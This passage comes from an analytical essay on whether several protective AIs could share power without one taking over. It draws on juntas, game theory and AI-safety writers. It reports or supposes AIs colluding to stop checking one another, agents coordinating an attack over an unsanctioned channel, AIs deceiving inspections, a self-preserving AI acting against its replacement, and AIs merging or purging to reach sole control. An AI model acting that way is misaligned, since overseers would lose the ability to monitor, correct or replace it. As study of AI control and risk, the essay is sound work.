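The sessions in New York lasted about two hours, and participants earned $20 on average. Nobody could promote loyal officers, recruit soldiers or inherit a dead colleague's army, and losing carried no physical danger. These experiments can therefore test whether people foresee a betrayal or reward a loyal partner, but not how a leader gradually becomes too strong to remove. Agranov and colleagues note that participants knew the experiment would not run far beyond the scheduled time. They cite evidence that people still behave differently in a game with no announced last round, so the random ending probably had some of its intended effect.

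It is also hard to learn about rare events from small samples. The main results for the groups that voted in New York come from 72 group games. If a disaster had a 4 percent chance of happening in each game, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 72 games. A 4 percent risk each year would be too high for a college that had to last for centuries.

### A simulated society with one ruler

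Simulations with AI agents avoid some of these limits because researchers can run them for many simulated weeks and repeat them often. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Yang and colleagues gave nine agents land and a little food and told them to survive. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a language model much weaker than those of 2026. Each day an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob, and the victim of a robbery could resist or concede.

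In all four baseline runs, every other agent eventually submitted to a single agent. This happened on day 21 in the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before this point to 4 percent after it, and farming rose from 48 to 74 percent. Dai and colleagues compare this to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

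The rules made this outcome very likely. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and brought its own subordinates along. Each concession by an independent agent therefore left one fewer of the original nine independent agents, and no action could restore independence. Agents that flipped a coin to decide whether to concede would also end up under one ruler if the simulation ran long enough.

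The instructions also told the agents that one who had lost many times to the same robber would no longer be right to resist. Other lines encouraged resistance, for instance by ranking glory above self-preservation, so the wording may have affected when agents submitted more than whether they did. When Dai and colleagues cut memory from 30 events to a single day, the agents took more than 90 days on average to reach one ruler. Some changes to how the model selected its responses delayed single rule or kept it from emerging before the run ended.

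The agents had no way to set up a collegial executive. They could not promise to defend each other as equals, vote on anything or join together to depose a superior. The simulation shows that these agents would accept a hierarchy when it was the only protection available, but not that they would have preferred it to shared rule. The peace that followed also resulted partly from the rules, because Dai and colleagues measured violence by counting resisted robberies, and subordinates were not allowed to resist their superiors.

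Dai and colleagues describe *Artificial Leviathan* as a thought experiment rather than a model of any real society. Some newer simulations are far larger. Dai and colleagues cite AgentSociety (2025), which has more than 10,000 agents and covers topics such as political polarisation and universal basic income. But more agents alone would not fix the problem with *Artificial Leviathan*. A fairer test would let agents leave a superior and make pacts among equals, and would compare the results with those of agents that choose at random.

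### Coordination without a ruler

An incident in July 2026 involved AI agents that could affect the world outside a simulation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents working in separate environments used an unsanctioned channel to communicate. METR's report of the same title (2026) describes how agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days. About 700 of them took part, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It is not clear from these totals whether any agent led the others.

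Coordination of this kind differs from consolidation, because members can stop checking one another while remaining equals with separate powers. Suppose three inspectors each miss 10 percent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, only one violation in a thousand will get past all three. If they have agreed to ignore violations, every violation will get past them, even though none of them commands the others.

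Human collegial executives have the same weakness, as Hamilton warned. Switzerland's councillors were still equals when they held on to their wartime powers, so an observer watching only for a dominant member would have missed the danger.

Measures that prevent one member from consolidating power may not stop members from colluding, and may even make it easier. Rotating the chair does not help if every member is colluding. Regular meetings can expose a power grab, but they also give members a chance to plan together. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, private messages helped pairs of players form lasting partnerships, some of which left the third player with nothing.

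## Whether the historical conditions would hold among protective AIs

AI systems can collude only while several of them hold separate powers. Writers on AI disagree about whether power would stay divided among very capable systems for long.

### One system or several

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One way this could happen is that whoever first makes a large enough breakthrough uses their lead to stop everyone else from catching up. According to a 2020 readers' summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thinks a lead of some months might be enough. He also expects an AI to use such a lead more ruthlessly than a government would. Wu (2022) explains in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that Bostrom thinks confusion, limited ambitions and poor coordination hold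 human organisations back but may not restrain an AI.

A world with many powerful AIs could also unite later. *Superintelligence* describes how one of them could gain a decisive advantage through a second technological leap, or how they could agree to a treaty to avoid wars and arms races. In his 2005 essay, Bostrom adds that agents could form a singleton by coming to accept the same values, or by adopting a moral code that favours those who follow it. A council of protective AIs that always agreed might already count as a singleton, which would make his prediction easier to fulfil than it sounds.

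In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) proposes that many AIs, with human help, band together against any system that tries to dominate. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans restrained bullies this way, partly because weapons let the weak kill the strong. Hendrycks warns that the arrangement would be useless if one AI were more powerful than the rest combined, the same condition that breaks a trio in the junta model. He thinks this could easily happen, since wealth and power are often concentrated among very few people. Even so, he finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one powerful AI.

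Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that bargains depend on balanced power. Two countries that can destroy each other have reason to keep the peace, but only until one finds a safe way to destroy the other. Bengio and colleagues expect the balance to fail between humans and AIs. Their reasoning gives more hope for a balance among AIs, which may be much closer to one another in strength.

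The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that several competing AIs are more likely than a single dominant one. In his account, a leader pulls away only if it can double its abilities much faster than its rivals can catch up. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a leader half a year ahead would manage only one or two rounds of improvement. He also suspects that each further gain in intelligence takes more resources than the last. Even a leader that could beat any single rival would have to face several together, as happens to the strongest player in many strategy games.

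Millidge is tentative about these conclusions. He observes that alliances in such games tend to settle into two nearly equal blocs that fight each other permanently. That would keep power divided, but it would protect the people living among them poorly.

### Humans as the outside enforcer

Humans would start with real power over protective AIs. People run the power stations and chip factories, and Bengio and colleagues expect AIs to depend on human industry until robots become as dexterous and common as people. States also have nuclear weapons. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* argues that a complete monopoly on power would probably require a way around nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar".

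But an AI that can stop other AIs from causing a catastrophe probably has many of the abilities needed to resist its human supervisors. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on how states might deter one another from building dangerous AI, argues that humans have already lost control if they hold it only in name. The Roman consul Bibulus had a valid veto in 59 BC but could not use it. A human committee with the legal right to switch off an AI could be similarly powerless if hospitals and power grids depended on that AI, or if it had persuaded the committee not to act.

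Humans may not need to overpower every AI to be useful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, point out that small states influence events by joining coalitions, and suggest that humanity could do the same. If one AI had 8 units of power and the other two had 3 and 4, humans with only 1.5 units could join the weaker pair and outweigh the strongest. But if all three AIs had 4 units and two attacked the third, humans would need more than 4 units to save it. Humans could therefore help contain one dominant AI long after they had become too weak to stop a majority of the AIs from removing another.

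Bengio and colleagues propose another source of help, Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail could then block actions that are too dangerous. Scientist AI could give human supervisors expert advice without adding another ambitious member to the college. However, it is a research plan, and even a perfect forecast of harm would not help if nobody could stop the dangerous system.

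Hendrycks also thinks that AIs should not be fully independent of humans, because the AIs might collude against them. He thinks, though, that people would have little to offer very advanced AIs. Engineers could make the systems depend artificially on human wellbeing, but he expects competition to favour systems that escape this dependence. Swiss councillors need votes from parliament every four years, whereas AIs would have no comparable need unless someone created one.

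### Separate and roughly equal force

The founders of a college of AIs could give each member the same amount of computing hardware, put the machines in different countries and bar any member from controlling another's. Rome's triumvirs started less evenly, since each brought whatever armies he had. But equal hardware would not guarantee equal power, because one system might use its share better than the others.

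Equal power also protects members only if they can defend themselves in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two AIs, a leader that attacks and a follower that defends itself, each as soon as it can. If *A* is the time an attack takes, *D* the time a defence takes and *L* the follower's lag, the leader wins whenever *A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and the follower is 15 days behind. If a defence takes 10 days, the follower is safe on day 25, but if it takes 20, the follower is ready on day 35, five days too late. In one illustration, someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take only days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more.

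The illustration fits rival projects better than protective AIs that one authority switches on at the same time. With no lag, the leader wins only if attacking takes less time than defending. The model also assumes that the two AIs cannot bargain, that each attack clearly succeeds or fails, and that there is only one round. A third AI that came to the victim's aid could change the result.

Some attacks may be much faster than any defence. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that secretly prepares a lethal virus. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could still take months or years. Several equal guardians might be able to punish such an attack but not prevent it. Their equality would then protect the public only if the attacker expected punishment and cared about it.

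Victory could also be more valuable for an AI than for a human ruler. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one AI might come to control everything, points out that a person who kills a rival can take his land but loses his skills. An AI could copy itself onto captured computers and use them fully. In the junta model, an expelled member's power disappears, so the model may understate the temptation to purge a colleague. But a threatened AI could arrange for its hardware or code to become useless if captured, leaving an attacker little to gain.

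Human rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Octavian took Lepidus's army largely by persuading its soldiers to change sides. Wu argues that the parts of an AI share its goals and so would never desert it. Hendrycks is less sure, because when an AI delegates work to other AIs, they may pursue goals of their own. If Wu is right, a weak member would be safer from desertion, but an ambitious one that ran thousands of loyal copies would need nobody else's cooperation. It would therefore lack a restraint that has stopped many human rulers, including Pinochet, who could not count on the other commanders in 1988.

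### How fast relative power can shift

Caesar took most of a decade to expand his army from four legions to about ten, which gave his partners time to respond. An AI with spare hardware could copy itself within hours. However, how fast the members grow matters less than whether some grow faster than others.

In the trio with powers 3, 4 and 5, the strongest member can dismiss the other two only after its power has grown by 40 percent relative to theirs. If its power doubles every six months while theirs stays constant, this takes about three months. If all three double their power every six months, it never happens. If the strongest doubles its power every five months and the others every six, it takes about fifteen months.

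Millidge expects slow divergence because training takes months and new chips and power stations take longer, and these limits apply to protective AIs too. A college of them could slow divergence further by capping each member's hardware. But he also points out that engineers can improve the ordinary software around a model much faster than they can train a new one. An AI may also benefit from greater size for longer than a human empire does, since it would have fewer quarrelling officials and its parts could exchange information far faster than people can.

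Wu adds that turning a breakthrough into power takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and the United States did not gain control of the world even while it alone had the bomb. Rivals also need only enough technology to resist the leader, which is usually easier to acquire than the means to conquer everyone. These are reasonable objections to the idea that any lead is decisive, but they are weaker if AIs shorten the time from discovery to weapon more than the time from discovery to defence.

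The other members also need time to agree on what to do. If the strongest member will outweigh them in three months, a coalition that needs two months to verify the growth and two more to settle on a response will be too late. Requiring human supervisors to approve each step would add to the delay, but without their approval the AIs could invent a threat as an excuse for a purge.

### Whether members can see one another's gains

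Engineers can inspect an AI's internal workings, as nobody could inspect Stalin's, and record how much computing power it uses. Hendrycks suggests that some neural networks could inspect others for dangerous plans. If inspections worked, members of a college of AIs would learn of a power grab sooner, much as the ruler's allies do in Boix and Svolik's model when a council meets regularly.

But passing an inspection does not prove that an AI is trustworthy. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, and Hendrycks fears that AIs could behave similarly. He adds that even a completely honest AI might report nothing wrong because it believed a dangerous plan was safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests for deception may mainly eliminate the clumsiest deceivers. A college that removed every member it caught could end up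 with members that were better at hiding their deception.

Bostrom expects better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and cryptography to make some kinds of singleton harder to create. Transparency can therefore protect shared rule, by letting three members see that a fourth is arming, or undermine it, by letting two plotters see that they can rely on each other.

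Sharing improvements may be safer than only monitoring them. *Paths to singleton* observes that leaks would help weaker projects catch up with the leader. A protective college could achieve the same effect deliberately by requiring each member to give the others any method that increases its abilities. Relative power would then change slowly even if absolute power grew fast. But a flawed method would spread to every member, and the college could lose the differences that let one system notice another's mistakes.

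### Terms of office and replacement

The death of Crassus left only Caesar and Pompey sharing power. An AI does not age, and its operators could restore a destroyed member from a backup at roughly its old strength. This would prevent the vacancies that have ended so many human power-sharing arrangements, provided that someone independent held the backups. If the other members held them, they could refuse to restore a colleague they disliked. Whoever chose which version to restore would have the same power as the officials who helped the Medici control Florence by choosing which names could be drawn for office.

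Limiting an AI's term is harder than limiting a Roman consul's, because an AI due for replacement might already have copied itself elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues point out that a self-preserving AI that expects a new version to replace it has reason to act at once, even if its plan may well fail. Consuls had less reason to take such risks, since they could hope for a province or another term.

Operators could promise to store the old version and perhaps run it again, which would resemble the pension that made defeat less frightening for Soviet leaders after Stalin. They could also try to build systems that do not mind being replaced. Such systems would make fixed terms much safer, but Bengio and colleagues think current training methods could produce self-preservation even when nobody intends it.

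Replacing members can also upset the balance, because new AI models are usually stronger than old ones. If the weakest of the three is replaced by a model with 10 units of power, the new member will immediately have more power than the other two, which have 9 between them. Replacing all three at once would avoid this, but would leave no experienced member to check the new ones. Limiting each successor's power would preserve both balance and continuity, but the college might then fall behind dangerous AIs outside it.

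### Common purpose and shared errors

AIs that cared only about preventing catastrophe would want more power only if it helped them protect people, so they would lack a junta member's motive for purges. This is probably the best reason to expect protective AIs to behave better than generals.

AIs with shared goals could still come into conflict. Hendrycks cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which neighbourhoods become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity. Protective AIs could likewise agree that a pandemic must be stopped but disagree about whether to close every biology laboratory. If one of them thought delay would kill millions, it might feel obliged to overrule the others, much as three French directors overruled their colleagues in 1797.

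Too much agreement is dangerous in another way. Bengio and colleagues think that several copies of the same AI, or an AI and its improved successor, might naturally collude because they would have the same goals. *Paths to singleton* goes further and assumes that agents with identical goals can coordinate so well that they amount to one agent. On that assumption, three copies of a protective AI would be a single ruler rather than a college.

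Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for having many AIs rather than one, and their argument depends on the AIs differing from one another. Suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI won, there would be a 90 percent chance that it did not share them, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side. They conclude that having many is probably safer, though they accept that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AIs.

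The result for a small college depends on how it makes decisions. The table compares three AIs, assumed to succeed or fail independently, with three identical copies.

| Chance that one AI is trustworthy | Three identical copies are trustworthy | At least one of three independent AIs is | At least two of three independent AIs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
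| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 97% |

Three independent systems are better than one at every level in the table if a single trustworthy member can veto a harmful act or warn people in time. If two members can outvote the third, three systems are worse than one when most AIs are untrustworthy. But a veto could also let a single untrustworthy member block the action needed to stop a catastrophe.

Independence is also hard to arrange. Developers train their systems on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, so their systems may fail together. Drawing the AIs from rival companies or governments would probably make them more varied, but it would also bring their owners' rivalry into the college.

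### What a binding promise would change

In the junta model, expelling Five would raise Three's share of the benefit from 25 percent (3/12) to 43 percent (3/7), and Four's from 33 percent (4/12) to 57 percent (4/7). Five is safe only because Three fears that Four would expel Three next.

Suppose that the members are AIs and can bind themselves in ways that the others can check. If Four promises never to expel Three, Three no longer has a reason to refuse to help expel Five, and Five loses its protection. Three doesn't need to make the same promise, because it would have only 3 of the remaining 7 units and could not expel Four.

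Four's promise does not have to be certain. Suppose Three cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and expects Four to betray it either in the next round or never. If *p* is the chance that the promise holds, the plot is worth about 3*p*/7 per round to Three, compared with 1/4 for staying loyal. Three therefore gains from the plot if *p* is above 7/12, or about 58 percent, so a fairly reliable method of commitment could be enough to break up the trio.

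Five could make binding offers too. It could promise Three 45 percent of the benefit for joining it against Four, and keep 55 percent for itself. Four could then offer Three 50 percent. However the three divide the benefit, some pair can find a division that both of its members prefer. If members can promise any division, those that sign first may be the safest, which would encourage a race to make secret deals.

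The same technology could make the college much safer if all three members bound themselves to defend any member that came under attack. But Three and Four would gain more from their private deal, so they might not agree to this. The founders would have to build this commitment into all three systems before any two could bind themselves separately, and make sure that later agreements could not override it.

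If protective AIs gain nothing from a larger share, the percentages no longer describe their motives. Three and Four might still join against Five if they disagree with it about policy. Each might have tolerated Five because it did not trust the other to consult it afterwards, and a binding promise to consult would remove that reason.

### Evidence that AIs could make such promises

The case for binding promises between AIs rests mostly on argument and on very simple programs. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by betraying the other, if they can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and betrays it otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting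 a different one.

A modern AI is far harder to interpret than a few lines of code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand, so a second AI could have all of them and still be unable to predict whether the first would keep a promise. It is also difficult to prove that the code on display is the code that is running, and that no other copy is free to break the deal. Reliable inspection would have to cover the hardware as well as the AI.

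Bengio and colleagues think superintelligent AIs may cooperate more easily than people, because they could communicate faster, examine one another's internal workings and reason better about joint decisions. *Paths to singleton* suggests that AIs could enforce agreements through reputation or by modifying themselves. Reputation is more familiar but weaker here, because an AI that betrays the others and gains complete control no longer needs their trust.

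The essay's most radical possibility is that two AIs merge their goals. If the weaker one holds 30 percent of their combined resources, the stronger could change itself to devote up to that share to the weaker one's aims. Consolidation could therefore begin with a fair bargain rather than a purge. For example, Three and Four could merge into one agent with 7 units of power, which would outweigh Five.

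The comparison between AIs and human rulers is weakest on the number of decision-makers. Anyone can count the members of a human college. Human rulers have tried to bind themselves with oaths and marriages, but Pompey's marriage to Caesar's daughter did not make the two men a single decision-maker. Three AIs might act as one from the start if they were copies of the same model, and a single AI might split into copies that came to disagree. The junta model's stable sizes of three and seven therefore give little guidance on how many protective AIs to build. Experiments would first have to establish which systems decide separately even when they could gain by acting together.
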